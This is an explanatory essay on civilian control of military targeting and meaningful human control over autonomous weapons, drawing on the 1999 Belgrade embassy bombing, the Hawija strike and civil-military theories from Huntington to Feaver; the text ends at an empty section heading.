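# Civilian control of tactical military decisions and meaningful human control over AI-enabled targeting

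## What it means to control an attack

Civilian control of the military means that armed forces are subordinate to elected or other political authorities. Few people in democracies dispute the principle, but people disagree about whether a president or defence minister should settle only the aims of a war or also choose which building a pilot bombs. A newer dispute concerns the software that armed forces use to find and rank targets, and weapons that can pick a target and fire without waiting for a person. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued about "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on an attack and answer for it. They disagree about exactly what the phrase requires.

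### One strike through the targeting cycle

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The crew's orders identified the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that handled military purchasing. The bombs killed three journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The American diplomat Thomas Pickering later explained the error to the Chinese government (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999), and CIA director George Tenet explained it to Congress (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). Both men spoke for the government that dropped the bombs, so they had an interest in saying that nobody knew the building was the embassy.

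Armed forces plan such attacks through a targeting cycle, which runs from finding and identifying a target to approving it, striking it and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases. The manual was published after the 1999 strike, but the events fit its outline well enough.

| Phase | What happens | Who can change the attack |
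|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits | President and defence secretary, through strategic guidance; the commander |
| 2. Target development | Analysts locate and describe targets and sort them into lists, including a no-strike list | Analysts; lawyers, by their advice; software that stores or suggests targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Planners and their computer models; lawyers; president or defence secretary, if the expected harm exceeds set criteria |
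| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander approves, amends or rejects the list | The commander |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units prepare and carry out the strike | Commander, pilot or operator; the weapon's own software, if it is autonomous |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the result and whether to strike again | Analysts and commanders |

CIA officers proposed the procurement agency as a target in March 1999. They had a street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. An intelligence officer in Washington had three maps, none of which showed the agency, and he found three landmarks about a mile to the east whose addresses he knew. He then used a technique that soldiers learn for working out a rough position in the field, drawing parallel lines from those streets to Bulevar Umetnosti and assuming that its house numbers followed the same pattern as theirs. They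 did not, and the real headquarters was some 300 metres from the building he picked. The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody at any of them asked how the officer had found the building.

None of the later checks caught the error. Staff compared the location with databases of places to avoid, but these all still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. Reviewers at the American military's European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what mapping analysts had entered in a database, a check that Pickering and Tenet both call circular. Others studied satellite images for flags or seals and saw none. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but no one asked them. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), CIA analysts working on the war followed the discussion of the target but had no special knowledge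 with which to correct it.

One officer did doubt that the building was the agency's headquarters. He had come across the proposal by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block away, and telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May. On the afternoon of 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list, called again, and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The people he reached understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. His warning never reached a manager who might have stopped the strike. The crew, flying high at night, could not have seen a flag, and their bombs hit the building they had aimed at.

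The target was the only one the CIA chose in the whole campaign, the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Planners had about three weeks between locating the building and bombing it, so the strike was not rushed. It was an example of what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call deliberate targeting. For targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan, staffs use dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs require the same standards of intelligence for both but acknowledge that staff may know less about a fleeting target before they strike it.

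### Which human decides, and whether a human decides

People located, reviewed and approved the target in Belgrade and released the bombs. Many of them had the authority to object, but they lacked information, so their involvement gave them very little control over what the bombs would hit.

Civilian control concerns which human decides on an attack, while meaningful human control concerns whether any human really decides, so an attack can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle, calculates that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission from its operator to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. If an elected president had personally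 approved the drone's firing rules, civilian control would be intact even though nobody had decided on that attack. In contrast, if a colonel with an afternoon to decide, good imagery and a lawyer at her side bombed a bridge that the president had ordered her to spare, a well-informed human would have made the decision, but civilian control would have failed.

Both kinds of control can also exist formally but be weak in practice. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Munitions inside set off a second explosion that wrecked the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had placed a "red card holder" in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, an officer who could veto any action outside Dutch rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom force may be used). According to Airwars, a group that monitors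 civilian harm, this officer knew that the damage might exceed the official estimate. But an official inquiry, reported in Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), found that the officer had no Dutch intelligence on the target, no way to verify the intelligence the Americans supplied and no Dutch military lawyer to consult.

Political control then failed at the assessment stage too. The Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, later gave parliament incomplete and incorrect information about the missions and the dead, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019, from journalists. A parliament cannot correct a practice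 that ministers hide or misdescribe. Just Security reports that the ministry has since promised new procedures that bring legal and intelligence expertise into the approval of every strike, which would give the veto holder a basis for deciding whether to use the veto.

### Why one strike matters at three levels

Military writers distinguish three levels of war. The strategic level concerns what a state wants from a war and what it will risk for it. The operational level concerns campaigns, the linked series of actions by which commanders pursue those aims in a region, and the tactical level concerns single engagements. Targeting takes place at all three levels, as the U.S. Air Force notes in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a chain of cause and effect to link each engagement to the strategic aim, and they warn that a tactical error can also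 have strategic effects, such as enemy propaganda, civilian deaths or a weaker alliance.

The embassy strike was tactically close to perfect, as five bombs hit one building without damaging its neighbours. But it did nothing for the campaign against Yugoslav procurement, and strategically it was a disaster. The American president had to apologise to China and send an envoy with charts and photographs.

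This is the main reason why politicians intervene in tactics. Alice Hunt Friend of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gives a second example in *"Micromanagement" and Military Operational Autonomy* (2017). In Somalia in 1993, a new and distracted White House let a peripheral mission continue under its own momentum. The hunt for one warlord ended in a battle that killed 18 American service members and troubled presidential decisions on the use of force for years. Friend nonetheless opposes the "3,000-mile screwdriver", the habit of adjusting distant operations from Washington. She argues that it is nearly always too slow and that the officials doing it rarely know enough. She would have presidents delegate execution and keep oversight, with closer scrutiny of covert and special operations, where failure or exposure does the most diplomatic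 damage. Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about when leaders should go further and overrule a commander.

### Five ways in which leaders shape tactics

Leaders have at least five instruments for controlling an attack, so "political interference" is too coarse a term for what they do. All five were available to the White House in 1962 and to governments at war in 2026.

A leader can choose the target, the weapon or the moment of attack. When that choice replaces the commander's own, it is an override, and the leader cannot easily disclaim responsibility for the result.

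A leader can also veto a target, which is another form of override if the commander wanted the strike. Under American procedure, staff send "sensitive" targets up to the president or defence secretary because of likely civilian harm, diplomatic trouble, environmental hazard or public anger. A politician needs less technical knowledge to veto a target than to choose one, but the veto works only if someone lower down notices that the target is sensitive, and no one in the Belgrade chain did.

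Standing limits apply even when the leader is asleep or busy. They usually take the form of rules of engagement, no-strike lists and civilian-casualty thresholds. If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than the threshold, it needs approval from a higher level. A limit can govern thousands of strikes at once, but its weakness is that it is written before the facts of any of them are known.

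Delegation means giving a lower level the authority to decide, within stated limits. A leader who lets a local commander approve strikes is still making a political decision, because it changes which strikes happen and how fast. Delegation continues inside the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a joint commander to delegate approval of target lists, and have that commander decide in advance which fleeting targets justify an immediate attack.

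Finally, leaders can reward some results over others with promotions, money, equipment or praise, without sending the unit an order. If a ministry gives scarce equipment to whichever brigade destroys the most vehicles, brigades will tend to look for vehicles, regardless of the campaign plan. In a CSIS analysis, Friend raises the general worry that tactical incentives can diverge from national purposes. Rewards are probably the hardest of the five to trace afterwards, because the minister's name will not be on the order to attack a particular target.

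### Where software enters

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to strike to a person. The distinction depends on which steps the software performs, regardless of how much it influences the result. A program that recommends a building to a tired officer may determine what is struck as much as a missile that homes in on a radar does.

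People usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop can stop a machine that acts on its own. In practice, the difference is what happens if the person does nothing: the weapon fires only when the human is on the loop. Trabucco's imaginary drone requests permission, like a system with a human in the loop, but proceeds if it gets no reply.

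Major Jason DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the "loop" metaphor. His paper *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which process the loop covers. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli's stronger objection is that the terms set no standard for the human's contribution. He cites the American C-RAM system, which detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down with a rapid-fire gun. A person certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing a button, near the limit of human reaction.

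In machine-speed engagement, attacks or recommendations come too fast for a person to examine each decision, so approval can become a formality. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can have the same effect even when there is plenty of time. DiNapoli is right that "in the loop" describes both a person who reviews carefully and one who approves without checking. Such terms are still useful because they show who has to act for a weapon to fire.

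### Three legal duties

The law of war imposes three duties on the attacker, whether a person or a machine picks the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the same basic principles.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian buildings. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test considers what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a case like Hawija depends largely on how large a second explosion the planners should have foreseen. The test also sets no fixed limit on civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike by a casualty estimate or a mechanical process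 alone. A civilian-casualty threshold therefore determines who must approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. By the American account, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was unintended and resulted from a failure to verify the target. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. To make this possible, the person who learns of the mistake must be able to reach someone who can still recall the aircraft or switch off the weapon.

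## Civil-military theories of when leaders should overrule commanders

Elected leaders can lawfully overrule a general on almost any point, provided they do not order a crime. Scholars of civil-military relations mostly accept this and argue about when leaders should do so. The debate is largely American and still centers on Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), whose ideas American officers learn early in their careers.

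### Huntington's bargain

Huntington, a political scientist, wanted armed forces that were strong enough to win wars but would still obey the government. He called his solution "objective control". Politicians decide whether to fight and for what purpose. They leave the planning and conduct of operations to officers, who stay out of politics in return. Huntington expected this autonomy to make officers experts in the "management of violence" who would defer to civilians on everything else.

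Huntington imagined a statesman who orders something "militarily absurd" by professional standards, in a matter with no political implications. In that case, he wrote, "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience." Risa Brooks quotes this passage in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) as evidence that Huntington gave officers a reason to resist civilian oversight.

But Huntington wanted a commander who discovers that a military decision has political implications to let the politicians decide. The force of his rule therefore depends on how many tactical decisions have no such implications. The choice between two routes up a hill may have none, but the choice of a building to bomb in a foreign capital usually does, as the embassy bombing in Belgrade showed. On a strict reading, Huntington permits politicians to override a large share of air strikes, including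 many that look purely military before they are carried out.

Brooks, of Marquette University, thinks that officers have learned a cruder version of the theory, in which operations belong to them. She distinguishes civilian authority, which exists if officers comply with orders, from fuller civilian control, which exists only if the use of force serves the government's goals. Huntington's norms support authority but can weaken control. Officers who think operations are theirs to run treat a minister's questions as interference. They also wait for a clear objective before they offer options, but politicians often need to know what is militarily possible before they can settle on an objective. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2015 that elected officials ask for options first and that the military is "hard-wired to do exactly the opposite". A general can also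 count an operation as a success because it met its military objective, even if it did nothing for the purpose of the war.

Brooks cites surveys that suggest many officers hold such views. In a 2013 survey of veterans who had served at high levels, 23% thought that an officer should resist carrying out an order they considered unwise, even at the risk of a court-martial, and 63% approved of leaving the service in protest at such an order, up from 28% in the late 1990s. In Heidi Urben's 2009 survey of American army officers, 55% agreed that partisan politics is often the main motive of civilians who tell the military what to do. These surveys measure attitudes, and an officer who approves of resistance on a questionnaire may never resist an order. They also can't show that Huntington is to blame, because people in most organisations dislike outside interference. Brooks grants this, but argues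 that Huntington's norms turn an ordinary irritation into a grievance about rights.

Politicians can adopt the same norms. Brooks's main example is Donald Trump, who in his first term loosened rules of engagement in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen or let commanders decide them. He said of his officers, "They don't have to call me to get approval to go into battle." Meanwhile the armed forces released less information about their operations. From October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan kept secret its casualty figures and its measures of how well Afghan government forces were performing, and in April 2019 it stopped regularly assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. Congress and the public need such information to judge the results of delegation.

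### Janowitz's police force and Cohen's argument

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, doubted that Huntington's two spheres could stay separate. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that war and peace were becoming hard to distinguish and that armies were turning into "constabulary forces", which resemble police more than conquerors. Officers in such a force deal with politics every day and have to understand it. Janowitz expected education, shared values and a sense of military honour to keep them obedient.

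Janowitz offers no rule for when leaders should overrule commanders, though his argument implies that they would need to do so less often. An officer who understands the political stakes will often leave a sensitive building off the target list without being told. The political scientist Peter Feaver objects that Janowitz adds little to Huntington on how civilians control the military day to day, because both rely on the officer's own sense of professionalism.

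Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) more directly attacks what Cohen calls the "normal theory". Cohen studied four wartime leaders who immersed themselves in military detail: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. From their example he derived the "unequal dialogue", in which politician and general argue bluntly and repeatedly but the politician has the last word. Leaders may question any detail, because any detail can turn out to matter politically and because generals often disagree with one another. A leader may therefore legitimately overrule a commander at any level, including on tactics, but should hear the commander and argue the matter through first. An obvious weakness of Cohen's evidence is that he chose four exceptional statesmen, and a mediocre minister who copies their habits may not improve a general's decisions.

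Feaver later named the two camps "professional supremacists", who worry most about civilians who micromanage wars and ignore military advice, and "civilian supremacists", who worry about officers who escape political direction. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, tested both views against President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send tens of thousands more troops to Iraq. Bush's key commanders recommended against this "surge", so a professional supremacist would have dropped it. But if Bush had simply imposed it, Feaver argues, a "revolt of the generals" might have destroyed the political support he needed at home. He concludes that Bush's hybrid approach worked better than either. This is one case about strategy rather than targets, and Feaver is not a neutral judge, because he worked on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time. His point about political support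 is still useful, since even a correct override can fail if the officers who must carry it out campaign against it.

### Working, shirking and the price of watching

Feaver's own theory, published as *Armed Servants* in 2003, borrows from economics. An employer (the "principal") hires someone (the "agent") to do a job but cannot see everything the agent does. The agent either works or shirks. *Agency Theory*, an article published by the South African conflict-resolution institute ACCORD, explains in detail how Feaver applies this to soldiers. An officer can shirk without being lazy, for example by energetically fighting a campaign that the president did not want, or by exaggerating the cost of an option he dislikes.

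Feaver holds that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong". In his view, officers should advise against a foolish order, strenuously if necessary, and then carry it out. He prefers foolish obedience to enlightened shirking, which directly contradicts Huntington's passage on absurd orders. The right to be wrong gives civilians the final decision but no reason to think that a particular override is wise.

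Most of the theory concerns how civilians get officers to work rather than shirk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer gains 4 by shirking, perhaps because he can fight the way he prefers, and loses 10 if he is caught and punished. If civilians have a 30% chance of catching him, his expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than his gain, so he shirks. At a 60% chance, his expected loss is 6, so he works. He switches from shirking to working when the chance of being caught passes 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

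Economists who use principal-agent models tend to assume that an agent who is caught is automatically punished. Feaver dropped that assumption because a government may hesitate to dismiss a popular general during a war. In his model, the officer therefore multiplies his chance of being caught by his chance of being punished if caught.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment if detected | Expected cost to the officer | Does he shirk for a gain of 4? |
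|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 3 | Yes |
| 60% | 100% | 6 | No |
| 60% | 50% | 3 | Yes |
| 90% | 50% | 4.5 | No |

If the chance of punishment falls below 40%, the officer shirks even when civilians are certain to catch him. Adding inspectors doesn't help such a ministry until it is willing to punish the shirking they find.

Closer monitoring also burdens the government. Suppose it loses 8 from each act of shirking, and that raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, with certain punishment, takes 3 per operation in staff, reports and delay. If every commander would shirk unless deterred, the extra monitoring prevents a loss of 8 at a loss of 3. If only one commander in four would, the expected saving is 2 and the extra monitoring isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is three commanders in eight. A government with some basis for trusting its officers is therefore right to monitor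 them less. It may also have less burdensome options. At the original 30% chance of detection, it could prevent shirking by setting a penalty above about 13.3 or by appointing an officer who gains less than 3 from shirking.

Real officers differ in what they want, so there is no single threshold at which they all start to comply. The calculation also leaves out the harm that monitoring does to an attack, since a target may drive away while officials review the strike. This risk favours advance approval for planned strikes with high political stakes, and standing limits with a later review for fleeting targets.

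Feaver's tools of monitoring range from unobtrusive to very intrusive. Civilians can screen officers before promoting them, or reward good conduct with more autonomy, which officers value for its own sake. They can rely on "fire alarms", outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who report problems. The Dutch public's discovery of its country's role in Hawija was one such alarm, but it came four years late. Civilians can also conduct "police patrols", which are audits, inspections and hearings that they start themselves. Feaver also counts rules of engagement as a tool of monitoring. At the intrusive end, civilians take back authority they had delegated, and an override does this for a single decision.

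More intrusion does not reliably produce more obedience. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, writes that closer oversight of the American services has "a mixed track record at best". He points out that the services' interests differ from one another's as well as from those of the civilians in charge, and looks for an alternative in the economist Gordon Tullock's work on bureaucracy. Feaver also acknowledges that the theory assumes the armed forces accept the government's right to punish them. Where coups are a real danger, a minister who punishes a general may lose his office. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic about such countries and suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union could do some of the monitoring and punishing.

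### Leaders who know enough and still defer

Feaver's model treats missing information as a central problem for civilians. If that fully explained their deference, leaders with good independent advice would overrule the military more often. Friend and Weiner (2022) examined this in *Principals with Agency*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, and found that the military's preferences prevailed in all three of their American cases. In the first, on special operations forces under Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush, the military had a near-monopoly on expertise. In the other two, on cyber operations and on Barack Obama's nuclear policy, civilians had plenty of other credible sources.

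Obama came to office wanting to reduce American reliance on nuclear weapons, and he had expert allies inside and outside government. In 2011 he ordered a review of which targets the arsenal had to cover. The military's own analysis showed that it could do this with fewer warheads than the 1,550 allowed by the New START treaty with Russia. But the chiefs would publicly endorse cuts only if Russia made similar ones, and the review ended without any cuts. In 2016 Obama considered a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but he dropped that too, although he favoured it.

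Friend and Weiner conclude that leaders choose to defer to the military because opposing it is politically damaging and siding with it is often useful. Their cases show that better information is not enough to make a president insist on his own view. Because all three cases end the same way, they cannot show how often leaders defer. Friend and Weiner do not test their political explanation against others. In the nuclear case, it is also unclear whom Obama deferred to. His civilian secretaries of defence, state and energy opposed the no-first-use pledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reportedly played a minor part in the decisive meeting.

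All of these decisions concerned policy, and a president might feel freer to cancel one air strike than to rewrite nuclear doctrine. But the political penalty that Friend and Weiner describe could apply to tactics too. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 83% of American civilians thought that a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice. Payne (2023), in a case study of the Iraq War, describes several strategies civilian leaders use to avoid a political penalty for going against the military.

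### Unpopular presidents and high technology

Other research suggests that presidents do intervene, and for electoral reasons. *Fighting in the War Room* (Chávez and Gannon, 2023) argues that a president with poor ratings will steer the armed forces away from ground troops and towards aircraft, missiles and drones. These weapons put fewer Americans at risk. They also give the White House more control, because a president can order a particular drone strike but cannot direct how a platoon enters a city. Officials can also more easily keep such operations secret, or publicise only the successful ones.

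To test this, the two political scientists used about 250 American military operations between 1989 and 2021. They ranked the means of force from most to least politically risky: ground troops, paramilitary forces, close air support, bombing, cruise missiles and drones. They then compared the means used in each operation with the president's disapproval rating in the preceding month. Higher disapproval was associated with less risky, higher-technology means in all nine of their statistical models. The models combined three ways of scoring the operations with three ways of accounting for the many operations that belonged to the same campaign. Operations with allies used lower technology on average, perhaps because partners share the casualties and the blame.

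The pattern is consistent, but Chávez and Gannon observe no overrides directly. They infer interference from the weapons used, and they acknowledge that generals may have wanted the same weapons. Drones also became more common over the period, so a link between their use and disapproval could partly reflect timing. The models compare operations under the same president, and some compare operations within the same campaign, but this only reduces the problem. The paper is also an unfinished conference draft.

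Its clearest example of electoral pressure is the dispute over how many troops to keep in Iraq. After the 2010 midterm elections, Obama's officials asked for proposals for a remaining force. General Lloyd Austin suggested 20,000 to 24,000 troops. As the White House kept rejecting his figures, he came down to 19,000, then 16,000, which he called minimally acceptable, and then 10,000. When the figure reached 8,000, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned the president in a memo that the mission could not succeed. Obama eventually withdrew the whole force. In Feaver's terms, the system worked because the elected leader decided and the officers obeyed.

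*Hamstrung* (Chávez and Gannon, 2023) opens with a less convincing case, a 2009 air strike in Afghanistan on a hijacked fuel tanker stuck in a riverbed. President Hamid Karzai said that more than 90 people had died and asked why no one had sent ground troops. The strike illustrates a preference for air power where soldiers on foot might have killed fewer civilians, but a German colonel ordered it, so it cannot show that politicians impose that preference on officers.

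### Is micromanagement a myth?

Professional supremacists usually cite Vietnam, where politicians chose bombing targets, as proof that civilians should leave tactics alone. Lamb (2020) rejects that lesson in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, a National Defense University study. He reviewed civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War and found that too little supervision contributed far more to poor strategic results than too much interference did. He also found that commentators have greatly exaggerated how often civilians micromanage. In his view, people even remember some failures of oversight, such as Somalia in 1993, as warnings against meddling.

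Lamb argues that the exaggeration is harmful because it discourages presidents from supervising the wars they start and encourages officers to keep them at a distance. It has also affected the armed forces internally. Under the American doctrine of "mission command," commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose how. Lamb thinks an excessive fear of micromanagement made senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan reluctant to make brigade commanders adopt tactics that had clearly worked.

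Under Lamb's test, leaders should overrule a subordinate only when their wider view shows them a danger to the whole enterprise that people further down cannot see, not because of personal experience or habit. A president who knows about secret talks with a neighbouring state has a good reason to veto a target near its border. A defence minister who once flew bombers does not have a good reason to overrule a commander just because he prefers his old squadron's tactics. But leaders apply the test to themselves, and a politician can nearly always claim to have the wider view. Cohen's dialogue would help because it obliges the leader to explain the supposed danger to someone who knows the situation on the ground.

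Friend, who wrote the study of deference with Weiner, disagrees with Lamb less than the phrase "3,000-mile screwdriver" suggests. In her CSIS analysis, she also treats Somalia as a failure of oversight, and argues that the White House should frequently question the Pentagon about strategic goals, the size of the force, expected casualties, costs and the effect on other commitments. She recognises that a single raid can have diplomatic consequences, as when Yemen's government temporarily prohibited American operations after a special forces raid in January 2017. But she objects to officials querying the movement of individual units or insisting on approving particular plans, which Lamb would occasionally allow.

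Lamb has the broader evidence on the historical question, although his result depends on how he classifies each episode. His history doesn't address Friend's complaint that Washington is too slow. Lamb and Friend can both be right, because a government can neglect the direction of a war while its officials fuss over details.

### When part of the agent is a machine

Huntington, Janowitz, Cohen and Feaver all assumed that the subordinate was a person. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, offers a way to think about software in the chain of command. It treats AI as an inexpensive means of prediction. Prediction here means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also requires judgment about what matters and how much.

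Suppose a program gives a 90% chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 10% chance that it is a civilian lorry. If destroying a launcher is valued at 10 and hitting a lorry at −50, the expected value of firing is 9 − 5 = 4, which favours the strike. If hitting a lorry is valued at −200, the expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, which favours restraint even though the prediction is the same. The program cannot supply the value assigned to hitting a lorry. No commander can lawfully reduce the protection of civilians to a calculation like this, but the example shows that the political choice lies in the limits leaders set on acceptable harm.

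Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that good data and sound judgment become more valuable as prediction becomes easier. Automation suits routine tasks with reliable data and an agreed aim. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, automation is premature and increases the risk of hitting the wrong target. If the data are good but people disagree about what matters, software can inform a human decision. Most strategic choices have neither good data nor agreed aims. They therefore expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated and more dependent on people. Their distinction is harder to apply to a program that ranks targets, because a ranking includes someone's view of which targets matter most, and the commander who reads it may not know whose view that is.

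Scholars have published little that applies principal-agent theory to military AI, and the theory needs some adjustment because punishment doesn't deter software. Software can still shirk in Feaver's sense, which only means doing something other than what the principal wanted. A program trained to find launchers shirks in this sense when it flags water tankers, even though it has no motive. Civilians would have to monitor the software by testing it before use and checking its results afterwards. Feaver's concern about selecting the wrong officers would apply instead to procurement, because suppliers have an incentive to oversell their products.

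The officer who approves the program's recommendations still responds to incentives. If he gains 4 units of benefit by approving targets without examining them, and loses 10 if punished, he will examine them only if the chance of being caught and punished is above 40%. That chance may be very low, because an approval without scrutiny looks the same on paper as a careful one. Recording how long he spent on each target and what evidence he opened would be an easy way to raise it.

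## What meaningful human control requires and what states have agreed

An officer who approves a target without opening the evidence takes part in the decision but has hardly any control over it. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and the law, called for "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy towards autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) identifies this as the first use of the phrase. Meaningful human control was a major theme among diplomats by May 2014, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, first discussed autonomous weapons.

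### Three sets of conditions

In its early papers Article 36 asked for:

- **Information.** The people who plan and carry out an attack know enough about the target, the surrounding area and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

It called for this control "over individual attacks". This is stricter than requiring control only over a whole campaign, which could let a general authorise a month of autonomous strikes with one signature.

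Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, expanded the list in a briefing for diplomats. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. From these they derive four conditions:

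- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Predictability depends on where a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. A missile that homes in on radar signals may behave predictably over an empty sea and unpredictably near a civilian airport. Roff and Moyes also allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that another system may intervene when a weapon is too fast for people. This makes the third condition easier to meet, but it also means that one machine may be supervising another when something goes wrong.

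Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who were then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, worked in the other direction. They looked at weapons already in use and asked what kind of control people had over them. They found three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
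- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre's test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have seconds to decide, knows about the enemy only through sensors and processors, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. They count this as meaningful control and think any usable definition must include it. They don't list later intervention as a condition, so a missile that nobody can recall meets their conditions more easily than it meets Roff and Moyes's.

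Starting from current practice risks making it the standard. Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing weapons should set expectations for future ones, and they regard where to draw the line as a political choice.

Horowitz and Scharre also separate two views of what meaningful human control adds to the law. On the first view, it is a principle of design and use that helps armed forces obey the existing rules. On the second, more demanding view, it is a further rule alongside distinction and proportionality. If an autonomous weapon complied with both of those rules in every attack but nobody had meaningful control over it, it would be permitted on the first view and forbidden on the second.

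Supporters of a further rule first cite an "accountability gap". If a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, its operator did not choose that target, and perhaps nobody answers for it. They also warn that a faulty weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it. Legislators could close the accountability gap by making a commander liable, and engineers could reduce the second danger with better testing. Third, supporters argue that weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgment that a person ought to make even if a machine would reach the same answer. This argument does not depend on how often the machine errs.

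### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what control is, which lists of conditions do not do. They drew on theories from the study of free will about when a person controls their own actions, and proposed two tests.

Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it, so it should behave differently when there is a good reason not to attack. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

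The tests apply to any system that combines people and technology, including maps, databases and aircraft, so they cover the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade even though it involved no autonomous weapon. NATO's planners had a reason to spare embassies and had databases for that purpose, so the system could in principle respond to the right reason. It failed the tracking test on the night of the bombing because it responded neither to the embassy's change of address nor to the officer who telephoned with doubts.

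Tracing also fails, or nearly does, because nobody seems to have both understood the method and been responsible for the decision to bomb. The officer who located the building apparently did not grasp how unreliable his method was, and the people who approved his work never asked about it.

Suppose that software had estimated the coordinates, and that a commander approved the strike despite having seen tests in which the software was often wrong by 300 metres. Tracing would succeed, because a person who understood the risk had accepted it, but tracking would still fail, because the bombs would hit an embassy that everyone had reason to spare.

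A weapon could pass both tests with nobody watching at the moment of attack, provided it responded well to the right reasons and someone suitable was responsible for it. Article 36 would probably reject that arrangement. A harder problem is whose reasons count. If a president wants a bridge spared and a colonel wants it destroyed, a weapon cannot track both their reasons. The tracking test alone does not settle whose should prevail, so an armed force also needs a rule of civilian control.

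### Where control sits

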